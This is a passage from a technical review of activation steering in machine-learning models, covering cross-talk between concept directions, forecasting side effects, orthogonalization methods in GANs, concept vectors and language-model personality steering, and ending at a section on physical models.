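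The main pattern does not explain every cross-effect. After it was removed, 80 to 85 per cent of the significant effects kept their sign, and 43 to 50 per cent lay mostly outside the pattern. In the two Gemma models, the part outside the pattern accounted for more than half of the effects on the core safety behaviours. Checking only whether steering changes the length of answers would miss much of its effect on refusals.

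### Why similar directions do not predict cross-talk

The angle between two directions cannot predict cross-talk for every pair. A smaller angle should mean that steering along either direction has more effect on the other's behaviour, but the angle is the same whichever one is steered, and the two effects often differ. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 per cent had effects of opposite sign. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A stricter test confirmed the opposite signs for all 39 such pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 89 of the 90 that it could examine in Gemma-3-12B, and 46 of 53 in Qwen.

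Cosine similarity, distance and any other symmetric measure f satisfy f(v_A, v_B) = f(v_B, v_A). A prediction based only on f is therefore the same for the effect of A on B and the effect of B on A. If one effect is positive and the other negative, the predicted sign is wrong for one of them.

Cosine similarity also predicts poorly for reasons other than its symmetry, since only a minority of pairs have opposite signs. Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line from cosine to measured effect using all but one behaviour, then predicted the effects for the one left out, and repeated this for each behaviour. The cosine explained 6 per cent of the variance in Gemma-3-4B, 1 per cent in Gemma-3-12B and 19 per cent in Qwen. The best of five variants, which first rescales the space so that ordinary representations vary about equally in all directions, raised the Gemma figures to 22 and 23 per cent.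 In Qwen it did worse than the plain cosine. Without the measured effects, a user would not know which version to choose.

The same weakness affects a common safety check, in which a steering vector counts as safe if it has a low cosine similarity with the refusal direction. Across steered behaviours, the correlation between this similarity and the measured effect on refusal was slightly negative in all three models. The confidence intervals included zero but excluded any correlation above 0.19, so a low cosine similarity is weak evidence that a vector is safe.

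Bigelow and colleagues found that the distance between two concepts better predicted how steering one would affect the other when the concepts were closely related. They steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and had it rate stories for six emotions, six genres and six arbitrary concepts, such as animals and magic. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. To predict such effects, they mapped the model's unsteered ratings in two dimensions and measured the distances between concepts. Distance correlated with the steering effect at 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for genres, explaining 42 and 18 per cent of the variance. It did not predict the effects for the arbitrary concepts.

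These correlations may be somewhat too high because they may include each concept's effect on itself. Six concepts give 30 effects of one concept on another, or 36 counting the effects on the steered concepts themselves, and the p-value of 0.01 reported for genres fits 36 better than 30. If the calculation included those six extra effects, which are at distance zero, the correlations partly reflect the unsurprising fact that steering affects its target most.

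This study is also one of the few to steer with probe directions. Pushing along the probe direction at a single layer had no effect on the ratings. Probes at later layers showed that the change faded within a few layers, consistent with the earlier finding that layers partly undo each other's output. Bigelow and colleagues therefore pushed at seven neighbouring layers, so their results for probe directions come from repeated pushes. For mean-difference directions, pushing at a single layer was enough to change the ratings.

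### Forecasting cross-effects from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues obtained better predictions by representing the steered behaviour and the measured behaviour in different ways. The steered behaviour i has its steering direction v_i, at the layer of the move. The measured behaviour j has a probe r_j, four or five layers later. The forecast follows in four steps:

1. Fit the probe on unsteered text, so that the judge's score for behaviour j is approximately r_jᵀh′ plus a constant, where h′ is the later representation.
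2. Fit a linear map W on the same text, so that h′ is approximately Wh plus a constant, where h is the earlier representation.
3. Replace h with h + αv_i. The predicted later representation changes by W(h + αv_i) − Wh = αWv_i.
4. Apply the probe to this change. The predicted change in the score is α r_jᵀWv_i.

Leaving out the step size, the forecast is the dot product

⟨Wv_i, r_j⟩

This is the earlier formula for later layers, with the fitted map W in place of the Jacobian J. It can also predict that steering one quantity raises a second, while steering the second lowers the first. Let thoroughness and uncertainty have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) at the earlier layer, with the same vectors as their probes at the later layer, and let W = [1, −0.3; 0.4, 1]. Steering thoroughness gives Wv = (1, 0.4), so disclosed uncertainty rises by 0.4. Steering uncertainty gives Wv = (−0.3, 1), so thoroughness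 falls by 0.3. The cosine between the two directions is zero, so it would predict no effect in either case.

J describes how the later representation responds to a change in the earlier one, while W describes how the two vary together in ordinary text, so W can pick up correlations that the network's computation does not produce. The best ridge penalty for W may reflect this difference. In all three models, the penalty that gave the best forecasts was heavier than the one that best predicted the later representations. A heavier penalty makes W rely more on directions in which ordinary representations vary a lot.

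The forecast needs 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered texts per model, while measuring the matrix needs about 128,000 steered ones. The forecast also covers behaviours that no known vector can steer.

Ong and colleagues tested it by leaving out each steered behaviour in turn and comparing the predicted order of its effects, from most negative to most positive, with the measured order. They did this for the 37 to 46 behaviours whose probes worked reliably on unsteered text. The table gives the average rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

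| Predictor | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the two steering directions | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Cosine after rescaling the space | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe applied directly to v_i, without W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Forecast ⟨Wv_i, r_j⟩ | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Probe applied to the actual change after steering | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Estimated limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

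When they left out a measured behaviour instead, the forecast reached 0.27, 0.34 and 0.37. With all 67 measured behaviours included, the figures for a new steered behaviour fell to 0.22, 0.30 and 0.27. The forecast is better than comparing directions, but still far from the limit.

For the second-last row, Ong and colleagues steered the model, recorded how the later representation changed, and applied the same probes to that change. The results were hardly better than the forecast, so most of the error comes from the probes and little from W. A probe used to measure cross-talk can recognise a behaviour well in ordinary text but predict poorly how steering changes the model's output. When they refitted the readout vectors to measured effects and tested them on new steered behaviours, the correlation rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. The later representation therefore contains much of the missing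 information in linear form, but probes trained on ordinary text do not capture it.

### Predicting the sign and the size

The forecast is most useful for predicting the sign of a change. Among the 10 per cent of effects it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right in 68 per cent of cases in Gemma-3-4B, 78 per cent in Gemma-3-12B and 71 per cent in Qwen. Always guessing the more common sign was right in 50 to 58 per cent. Plain cosine similarity did nearly as well as the forecast, at 66, 75 and 67 per cent, and the differences were not statistically significant. Modelling the layers in between therefore has a clearer advantage for predicting the order of the effects than for predicting their sign.

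The forecast was more accurate for effects that turned out to be large. When an effect was among the largest tenth in both the forecast and the measurements, the forecast sign was right in 90 to 97 per cent of cases. But the largest tenth in the forecast included only 18 to 23 per cent of the effects that were in the largest tenth when measured.

A simple average identifies the largest changes better than the forecast does. Each measured behaviour's change is averaged over the runs that steer other behaviours, and the behaviours are ranked by the size of that average. Of the top five behaviours in this ranking, 42 to 54 per cent were among those that changed most, compared with 25 to 34 per cent for the forecast. Some behaviours seem to change whichever behaviour is steered. The choice of measured behaviour explained 34 to 49 per cent of the variance in the size of the effects, while the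 choice of steered behaviour explained only 5 to 15 per cent.

This baseline requires a measured cross-effect matrix, so it can't be used on a model that nobody has steered before. If a matrix exists, one could use the average to decide which behaviours to check and the forecast to guess whether they will increase or decrease.

The length of Wv_i also roughly predicts a vector's total cross-effects. When the steered behaviours were ranked by this length and by their total cross-effects, the correlations between the rankings were 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65. Directions that disrupt the text more had smaller usable steps, so the comparison also depends on step size. Adjusting for step size lowered the correlations to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the first was no longer clearly different from zero.

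### Comparing directions at equal success

A direction that barely affects its target will usually have few side effects too. A fair comparison therefore requires either matching the target response across directions or plotting a curve of side effects against target response for each one.

de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, took the first approach with Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that answers questions about pictures. They moved the representations of the image regions that showed an object, for example to make a yellow taxi count as pink. One direction was the difference between the average representations of two classes, and another came from the weights of a ridge probe.

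Their own method, DaP, starts from a question such as "Which word best describes the color of this object?" It computes how the model's internal answer depends on the object's representation and averages this over a few images, which gives a Jacobian J_q for the question q. The direction from yellow to pink is then

J_qᵀ(u_pink − u_yellow)

where u is the vector that the model uses to score a word as its answer. This is an output readout mapped back to the layer of the move, and to a first approximation it is the direction in which the difference between the two scores rises fastest.

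For each method, they chose the step size at which the model gave the target answer in 40 per cent of cases. They then asked the model about unrelated attributes and the object's name. The first two columns of results cover 570 attributes tested with yes-or-no questions, and the last two cover colour, material, shape and activity. Each figure is the percentage of answers that changed.

| Direction | Yes-or-no: other attributes | Yes-or-no: object name | Four types: other attributes | Four types: object name |
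|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between class averages | 6.3 | 19.7 | 9.5 | 23.1 |
| Ridge probe | 6.2 | 16.8 | 5.9 | 10.9 |
| DaP, 1 example per concept | 3.2 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| DaP, 16 examples per concept | 2.6 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 8.7 |

DaP caused the least cross-talk in both tests, but its lead over the probe was larger in the first. In that test, on yes-or-no attributes, the probe had 16 examples per concept and changed the object's name more than three times as often as DaP. In the second, on four attribute types, the probe had 256 examples per concept, and cross-talk was 10.9 per cent for the probe and 8.7 per cent for DaP. Much of the gap in the first test may therefore be due to scarce training data, although the attributes also differed.

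The difference between class averages did worst throughout. This fits the earlier result that a mean difference captures correlated concepts, since many attributes are more common in some kinds of object than in others. It also qualifies the case for mean differences, which was that they change the target strongly for a given level of general disturbance. Bigelow and colleagues instead found less cross-talk for mean differences than for probe directions, but their mean differences had a smaller maximum effect on the target, so the comparison was uneven.

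### The trade-off between target effect and side effects

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, took the second approach and compared whole curves. They tested 23 methods on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, including mean differences, probe weights, learned interventions, fine-tuning and prompting. A language model rated how clearly each answer expressed the target concept, from 0 to 2. Other tests covered fluency, relevance to the instruction, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and refusals. For each of these, they defined

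side effect = score without steering − score with steering

after arranging all scores so that higher is better. A positive value means that steering made the model worse. They put eleven side effects on a common scale and averaged them.

The target effect and the average side effect generally increased with step size. On both models, every activation steering method that made the model express the concept more strongly than the main prompting method did also had larger average side effects. That prompting method placed a short passage about the concept, written by another language model, before the instruction. Some steering methods did better than prompting on individual tests.

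Across 50 concepts in the smaller model, prompting raised the concept rating by 0.96 points and lowered relevance by 0.11 and fluency by 0.01. A-PSR, a learned method that adapts the steering strength to each token, raised the concept rating by 1.31 but lowered relevance by 0.48 and fluency by 0.07. The mean-difference direction raised the concept rating by only 0.31 and lowered relevance and fluency by about 0.26 each. Probe weights are not in this comparison, which excludes methods that improved a combined score for concept, relevance and fluency by less than 0.1.

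A fall in relevance or mathematics scores could reflect either general disturbance or cross-talk with a particular concept. Reversing the step can help distinguish them, because general disturbance should do similar damage in both directions. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the target, and that steering the opposite way removed or reversed the improvement. If a step along v raises a score by 2 points and the opposite step lowers it by 4, the effect that depends on direction is 3 points (half the difference between the two changes), and the effect common to both steps is a loss of 1 point (half their sum).

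The side effects also depend on the prompts. When Yang and colleagues switched the prompts from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the target effect usually persisted, but the loss of relevance grew for 11 of 13 methods. For the mean-difference direction, it rose from 0.27 to 0.61 points. Tests on a single kind of prompt can therefore understate the side effects of steering.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found a similar trade-off for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. As the step grew, the target behaviour usually increased at first and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Relevance averaged 44 out of 100 with steering and about 80 with prompting. Steering was slightly better than prompting at expressing personality traits (91 against 88) but much worse at imitating public figures (51 against 89). The distance between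 the positive and negative examples did not predict the strength of the steered behaviour (correlation −0.045 across the 50 behaviours).

### What can be compared across the studies

The studies differ in what they moved, how far they moved it and how they measured the result.

| Study | What was moved | Step size | Readout | Measure of cross-talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller and colleagues | Autoencoder features | Five times the highest natural value | Final-layer probes | Target response divided by the sum of other changes |
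| Ong and colleagues | Mean-difference directions | Widest range that keeps the text intact | Judge model's scores | Change over the whole range |
| Bigelow and colleagues | Probe and mean-difference directions | Several strengths | The steered model's own ratings | Change in the other ratings |
| de Senneville and colleagues | Class averages, probe directions and DaP directions | Step that gives 40 per cent success | The steered model's answers | Share of unrelated answers that change |
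| Yang and colleagues | 23 methods, some without activation steering | Curve over each method's strengths | Judge models and standard tests | Average loss on eleven measures |

Comparisons within a study are the most reliable, because the methods share the same models, prompts and readouts. The finding that unintended changes are common also holds across all five studies, despite their different designs. The sizes of those changes can't be compared across studies, because there is no way to convert between 0.2 points on a judge's scale, a change in a probe's log-odds and 6 per cent of answers flipping.

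Figures that look comparable still depend on how each study was designed. The share of significant effects would rise with more prompts, because smaller effects would pass the test. Selectivity falls as researchers add concepts to the sum, even if no single effect changes. An average over several tests can hide a large loss on one test if scores on the others rise. The two studies that measured the most complete cross-effect matrices steered along autoencoder features and mean differences, so their figures may not hold for probe directions.

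Results would be easier to compare if studies stated the target response and measured each readout in its own standard deviations, the common scale from earlier. A study could then report, for example, that raising decoded sadness by one standard deviation raises decoded anger by 0.4 standard deviations. It would also have to state the layer of the readout and the inputs used to calculate the standard deviations, because the figure would depend on both.

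## Does making concept directions orthogonal remove the cross-talk?

Making two concept directions orthogonal can cancel cross-talk in one chosen readout, but other readouts of the same concept may still change. Orthogonalizing also weakens the effect on the target, and if the two concepts share a component, it removes part of the target concept. Removing the correlation between the concepts from the data avoids some of these problems but requires labels for every concept involved.

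### Projection in face generators

The best-known early use of the idea was in editing artificial faces. A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code and written z, into a picture. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, looked for directions among these codes that control pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. They generated 500,000 faces and scored them with an image classifier. For each attribute they took the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, and trained a linear support vector machine on most of their codes. The unit vector n at right angles to its boundary is the attribute's direction, and the edit is

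z → z + αn

This is the same move as h + αv, applied to the input of the generator.

The directions for pose and smile were almost orthogonal to the others, but those for age, gender and eyeglasses overlapped with one another. The table shows the cosines between these three in the generator PGGAN, with older, male and wearing glasses as the positive directions. It also shows the correlations between the attribute scores of the generated faces.

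| Pair | Cosine of the directions | Correlation of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gender and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |

Shen and colleagues attribute the overlap to PGGAN's training data, celebrity photos in which older men are more likely to wear glasses. The two columns are similar because the generator's latent codes come from a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction. If each score is also proportional to nᵀz, the correlation between two scores is exactly n₁ᵀn₂. Filters and patterns therefore coincide for these codes, but they rarely do inside a network, so a method that works on latent codes may work less well there.

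To change attribute 1 without changing attribute 2, Shen and colleagues subtract the part of n₁ that lies along n₂:

n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂)n₂

They call this conditional manipulation. To hold several attributes fixed, they subtract the projection of n₁ onto the space spanned by those attributes' directions. Ageing a face along the original direction tended to make it look male, while the projected direction hardly changed its gender. The evidence in both the first paper and the longer version by Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), *InterFaceGAN*, was a selection of edited pictures.

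The longer version did measure edits along the original directions, scoring 2,000 faces before and after. In PGGAN, moving along the age direction raised the age score by 0.50, the gender score by 0.35 and the eyeglasses score by only 0.08. But moving along the eyeglasses direction raised the age score considerably.

Projection did not help in the intermediate latent space of a second generator, StyleGAN, which first converts z into an intermediate code. Almost all the attribute directions in that space were already orthogonal, so there was almost nothing to subtract. Moving along the age direction still raised the eyeglasses score by 0.20, compared with 0.54 for age. In the first paper, Shen and colleagues explain that StyleGAN had learned an age direction that includes glasses but is orthogonal to the direction for glasses alone.

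### What a projection guarantees

In the earlier example, v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6. Subtracting 0.6v_B from v_A gives (0.64, −0.48), which has length 0.8, so the new unit direction is (0.8, −0.6). A step of 2 along it adds (1.6, −1.2) to the representation. The first two rows of the table show the effect on the original probes, and the other two show the effect on other readouts of B.

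| Readout | Weights | Step of 2 along v_A | Step of 2 along the projected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | (3, 0) | 6 | 4.8 |
| Probe B | (1.2, 1.6) | 2.4 | 0 |
| A second probe for B | (1.6, 1.2) | 3.2 | 1.12 |
| Probe for B at a later layer | (1.2, 1.6) | 4 | 1.28 |

The response of A falls by a fifth because the projection removes part of v_A. In general, projecting out a direction whose cosine with the target direction is c leaves √(1 − c²) of the target response. At a cosine of 0.87, only 49 per cent remains. Lengthening the step, here from 2 to 2.5, restores the response but disturbs the representation more.

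The projection guarantees algebraically that the reading of probe B does not change. The reading of a second probe for B, which has a cosine of 0.96 with the first, still rises by 1.12, even though the two probes are closer than Gao and colleagues' refitted probes typically were to one another. Checking whether the cross-talk is gone therefore requires a probe that was not used in the projection.

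For the last row, the layers in between multiply the step by J = [1, 0; 0.5, 1], the matrix from the harm and refusal example. This turns (1.6, −1.2) into (1.6, −0.4), which is no longer at right angles to the weights for B. Keeping the later reading fixed would require projecting out Jᵀr_B = (2, 1.6) instead of w_B. Since J varies from input to input, no single projection does this exactly for every input.

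It also matters which vector one projects out. A probe's reading stays fixed if the step is at right angles to its weights, which are a filter. Many steering studies instead make mean-difference directions orthogonal to one another, and these are patterns. Suppose a network represents A along a = (1, 0) and B along b = (1, 1), and the two concepts are uncorrelated. Moving along a already changes A without changing B. Projecting b out of a gives (0.5, −0.5), which equals a − 0.5b, so the projection introduces cross-talk by lowering B by half a unit for each unit of A added.

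### Removing the correlation from the data

Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-attribute balanced sampling for disentangled GAN controls*, changed the data instead of the vectors. They generated a million PGGAN faces, labelled them with a classifier and dropped the uncertain cases. They then picked 1,000 faces in which all 16 combinations of four yes-or-no attributes (glasses, gender, smile and age) were about equally common. For each attribute's direction, they used the difference between the average latent codes of faces with and without it. Balancing makes the correlation ρ between the attributes roughly zero, which removes the ρb term from the mean difference a + ρb.

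They compared this with the original directions and with projected ones, using the average change in classifier scores over 2,000 faces. The positive direction for age is "younger".

| Move towards | Readout | Original | Projected | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | Glasses (target) | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| | Gender | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| | Age | −0.29 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Male | Gender (target) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
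| | Glasses | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| | Age | −0.22 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Younger | Age (target) | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| | Gender | −0.31 | −0.11 | −0.13 |
| | Glasses | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

Both remedies removed most of the cross-talk. For glasses, projection reduced the target response by almost a third and balancing reduced it by less than a fifth. For gender, projection left slightly less cross-talk than balancing. Neither worked well for age, where even the balanced direction changed gender almost as much as it changed age.

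Part of the advantage of balancing may come from how Doubinsky and colleagues computed the directions. The original directions came from support vector machines with a fixed penalty, while the balanced ones were mean differences. On balanced data, a heavier penalty alone reduced cross-talk with little loss of target response. The same classifiers labelled the faces and scored the edits, so any bias in them would affect both steps and could go unnoticed.

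Balancing requires enough examples of every combination of attributes. When Doubinsky and colleagues raised the sample to 10,000 faces, they ran out of examples of the rare combinations and cross-talk increased, although reusing the rare examples reduced the problem. Each additional binary attribute doubles the number of combinations, so ten attributes have 1,024.

The balanced directions were nearly orthogonal, which Doubinsky and colleagues had not expected. This suggests that much of the original overlap came from the sample.

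Joint regression also removes the ρb term, without discarding any data. It predicts each entry of h from the labels for all the concepts at once:

h ≈ z_A a + z_B b + constant

The estimate of a is the change in h when A rises by one unit and B stays the same. Write p_A = a + ρb and p_B = b + ρa for the patterns that one gets by treating each concept separately. With standardised labels, the joint estimate is

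a = (p_A − ρp_B) / (1 − ρ²)

Projection also subtracts a multiple of p_B from p_A, but the multiple depends on the angle between the patterns, not on the correlation between the labels. The table shows how much B changes for each unit of A in the three earlier noise-free cases, all with a = (1, 0).

| Direction b | Correlation ρ | Mean difference p_A | p_A with p_B projected out | Joint regression |
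|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.6 | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.6 | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

In the second row, projection subtracts 0.88 times p_B instead of the correct 0.6, and the cross-talk changes sign without getting any smaller. Joint regression gives the correct direction in all three cases and keeps any real overlap between a and b.

Joint regression has to predict h from the labels. A single ridge regression that predicts all the labels from h gives each concept the same weights as a separate fit with the same penalty, so it removes no cross-talk. Joint regression also becomes less precise as the correlation ρ grows, because the variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ²), which is 1.6 at a correlation of 0.6 and 10 at 0.95. The method assumes that the concepts' effects add up and, like balancing, cannot correct for an unlabelled concept.

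### Penalising overlap between concept activation vectors

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, adjust the concept activation vectors for many concepts together. They start from pattern-CAVs and minimise

L = L_CAV + γ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

L_CAV measures how well the vectors fit the data. The rows of C are the CAVs, so CCᵀ is a table of their cosines. The second term sums the squared cosines between different concepts. The weight γ sets the balance between fitting the data and making the vectors orthogonal. A variant penalises chosen pairs of concepts more heavily than the rest.

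They tested the method on CelebA, a set of celebrity photos with 40 labelled attributes, and on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds in which they gave each type of beak a 70 per cent chance of appearing with a particular type of tail. In the image classifiers VGG16 and ResNet18, the CAVs became almost or completely orthogonal within 300 rounds of training. On average, they detected their concepts nearly as well as before, but the change varied by concept. In VGG16, detection improved most for "pale skin" and worsened most for "young". When γ was too large, the vectors were orthogonal but no longer detected their concepts well.

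But good reading scores do not rule out cross-talk. In the first row of the last table, projection turned a clean pattern into the filter for A, and an orthogonality penalty could do the same.

Erogullari and colleagues also tried the vectors in two steering tasks. In the first, they added a necktie to photos by shifting an image generator's internal code along each vector. The ordinary CAV also added moustaches and eyeglasses, while the orthogonal one mostly added just the necktie. They show this with example pictures and don't score the other attributes.

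The second task gives firmer evidence. They trained VGG16 to recognise blond hair after adding a timestamp to 40 per cent of the photos of blond people but 0.5 per cent of the others. They also added a white box to half of the photos with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. The network learned to use the timestamp, so its accuracy was poor when they added one to every test photo. They then removed the timestamp component from the representation while the network ran.

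With the ordinary CAV, accuracy improved slightly on the altered photos but dropped significantly on clean ones. With the orthogonal CAV, the network did well on both sets. The ordinary timestamp CAV probably did worse because it contained much of the direction for blond hair, which was strongly correlated with the timestamp in training. Blond hair is one of the 40 labelled attributes, so the penalty would have pushed the timestamp CAV away from that direction. The test covers one planted artefact in one network, and it shows that the orthogonal CAV did less damage when a concept was removed. It doesn't show whether the same would hold when adding one.

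### Steering several traits in language models

In language models, researchers have mostly used orthogonal directions to steer several traits at once. They usually measure whether the steered traits interfere with each other, and less often whether other traits change.

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, found substantial overlap between mean-difference directions for the Big Five personality traits. The cosine was 0.68 between extraversion and openness and −0.55 between agreeableness and neuroticism. They report that making all five directions orthogonal caused a "substantial drop in steering efficacy", but give no figures. They then orthogonalized only pairs with a cosine above 0.5.

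Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the traits share components that the model needs to write coherently, and that removing these components pushes the representation outside its usual range. Geometry alone could explain part of the drop. Given their cosines, projecting the other four directions out of openness would leave only about 65 per cent of its length, so a step of the same size would move the representation much less along the original direction.

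Studies disagree about how much personality directions overlap. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports nearly orthogonal directions for the Big Five, but explicit personality cues in the prompt still overrode the steering. *PERSONA* (2026) finds correlations between traits such as nervous and careless, but reports that users can still combine the vectors because their side effects remain predictable. Combining them this way doesn't remove the side effects, but users can plan for them.

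In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) reduce overlap by fitting probes in sequence. They train a logistic probe for the first trait as usual. For the second, they add the first probe's direction to some of the training representations at random strengths, then train the new probe on the shifted and unshifted representations together. They train each later probe the same way, using representations shifted along the earlier probes' directions.

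This works because the random shifts act as a distractor, so the new probe learns weights that cancel them. The probes also act at different layers, so the training data already include the effects of the layers in between on the earlier steps. The second probe therefore learns weights that are insensitive to a step along the first direction, but a step along the second direction may still change the first trait.

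One experiment steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct toward higher extraversion, higher neuroticism and lower agreeableness at the same time. GPT-4 rated the model's answers to a personality questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Probes fitted independently | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
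| Probes fitted in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| In sequence, at random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

Fitting in sequence moved all three traits much further and disturbed the text less, although perplexity still rose by 46 per cent. The method had almost no useful effect at random layers, so the choice of layer mattered as much as the fitting. The comparison does not include scores for openness and conscientiousness, which were supposed to stay the same. Hoppe and colleagues note that each trait tolerates less steering as the number of active traits grows.

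*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* combines two changes. The first is to set a representation's position along a steering direction to a chosen value, instead of adding a fixed amount. If two directions overlap, setting the second position partly undoes the first. The second change avoids this by writing the representation as

h = c_A u_A + c_B u_B + remainder

where u_A and u_B are the steering directions, and then setting c_A and c_B. The order no longer matters. The paper calls this orthogonalisation, but the directions keep their original angle, and changing c_A still moves h along u_A.

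The experiments on Llama 2 7B Chat measured how much the score for one trait in a pair varied as the strength of the other trait changed. The table gives the average standard deviation for trait pairs with cosines between 0.62 and 0.87, and the result for one pair that was almost orthogonal from the start.

| Method | Overlapping pairs | Wealth-seeking, while steering short-sightedness (cosine 0.03) |
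|---|---|---|
| Adding both vectors | 1.51 | 0.57 |
| Setting positions, measured trait first | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| Setting positions, measured trait second | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Setting c_A and c_B together | 0.83 | 0.22 |

Interference fell by more than half even for the pair that hardly overlapped, so setting positions must account for much of the improvement. The change of coordinates mainly divides the remaining interference more evenly between the two traits.

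Considerable cross-talk remained in a test with warmth and sycophancy. Without steering, the model preferred the warm answer in 61.5 per cent of cases and the sycophantic one in 85 per cent. Adding both vectors, to steer towards warmth and away from sycophancy, lowered these figures to 30 and 51.5 per cent. The new method also lowered sycophancy to 51.5 per cent, but warmth still fell to 43 per cent, although the researchers were trying to increase it. They say that their method does not eliminate interference, and that the two traits may be intrinsically linked. Their data also contained hardly any examples that were warm but not sycophantic, which a change of coordinates cannot supply.

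### Making some changes more costly than others

A projection protects the concepts that someone has named. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, try to limit changes in all other features at once. They scale the representation h and the target direction d to length one, and look for the new representation x that minimises

(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), subject to ‖x‖ = 1 and dᵀx = c

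where c is the cosine that x should have with the target. If f is the direction of some other feature, fᵀ(x − h) is the change in alignment with it. Averaging the square of this change over all features gives the expression above, with Σ equal to the average of ffᵀ. Since nobody can list all the features, they replace Σ with the average of hhᵀ over representations of ordinary text. Changes then cost more in directions where ordinary representations have large components. If Σ were the identity matrix, the solution would be the shortest rotation from h towards d.

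This cost is nearly the reverse of the one behind the most typical step, which penalised directions where the data hardly vary. A low-cost step can still change other concepts, as the example with a signal s and a distractor n, h = s(1, 0) + n(1, 1), shows. There Σ = [2, 1; 1, 1], and we ignore the fixed length for simplicity. With d = (1, 0), the steps (1, 0) and (1, −1) increase alignment with the target equally, but their costs are 2 and 1, so the method selects the second. The first step raises s by 1 and leaves n unchanged, while the second raises s by 2 and lowers n by 1. The cost measures changes in alignment with the patterns, which need not match changes in the concepts.

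In the experiments, the method steered more successfully than the plain rotation while preserving performance on general tests. In the best cases, it improved accuracy by 20 per cent over adding a vector at the same rate of steering success, and improved steering success by 30 per cent over another rotation method. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the cost also had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on six tests. But the cost rises and accuracy falls as steering gets stronger, so many other measures of the size of a change would probably have a similar correlation. The tests also measure general ability rather than particular concepts.

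### When orthogonality helps

Projection works best when one particular readout must stay fixed, that readout's weights are reliable, and the overlap is moderate. It is less useful for preventing side effects in general. Ong and colleagues found that the angle between concept directions predicts cross-talk poorly, so making the directions orthogonal won't necessarily remove it.

If the overlap between two concept directions comes from the sample, as it largely seems to in PGGAN, balanced data or joint regression can remove it, so there is no need to guess how much to subtract. Any overlap that remains probably reflects a component that the two concepts share in the network, and projecting that component out removes part of the target concept.

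Making one concept direction orthogonal to another can change the concept it represents. For example, projecting luminosity out of a stellar-mass direction leaves a direction for mass at fixed luminosity. Similarly, if agreeing with people is part of what makes a reply warm, removing agreement from a warmth direction leaves a narrower trait. A researcher may want either of these new directions, but that depends on the research question, not on the geometry.

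When the unwanted concept has no labels, a mean-difference direction can still be split into components. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Disentangling Steering Vectors* by training a small sparse autoencoder on differences between paired representations. They found components related to refusal inside a direction for unsafe answers, and removing these changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. The method still requires someone to decide which components belong to the unwanted concept.

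## What happens in models of galaxies and physical systems?

In models of galaxies, fluids and moving objects, researchers can compare the effects of steering with known physics. Steering changes the intended quantity in several of these models, but few experiments measure what else changes. When researchers show other quantities, some of the changes agree with the physics and others contradict it.

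### Why physical quantities are useful test cases

Many physical quantities are related by laws that fix how much one must change when another does. For example, a galaxy's specific star formation rate is the mass of new stars it forms each year divided by the mass of the stars it already has. Doubling the stellar mass while keeping star formation the same must therefore halve the specific rate. No such law fixes how much anger should change when someone steers a language model towards sadness.

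When a galaxy's mass doubles, the correct change in its specific star formation rate (the rate per unit mass) depends on what the experimenter wants to hold fixed. If the star formation rate stays fixed, the specific rate falls by half. But massive galaxies tend to form more stars, and among galaxies that are still forming them, the rate grows roughly as the mass raised to a power below 1. If that power were 0.8, a galaxy of twice the mass would form stars 74 per cent faster, and its specific rate would be only 13 per cent lower.

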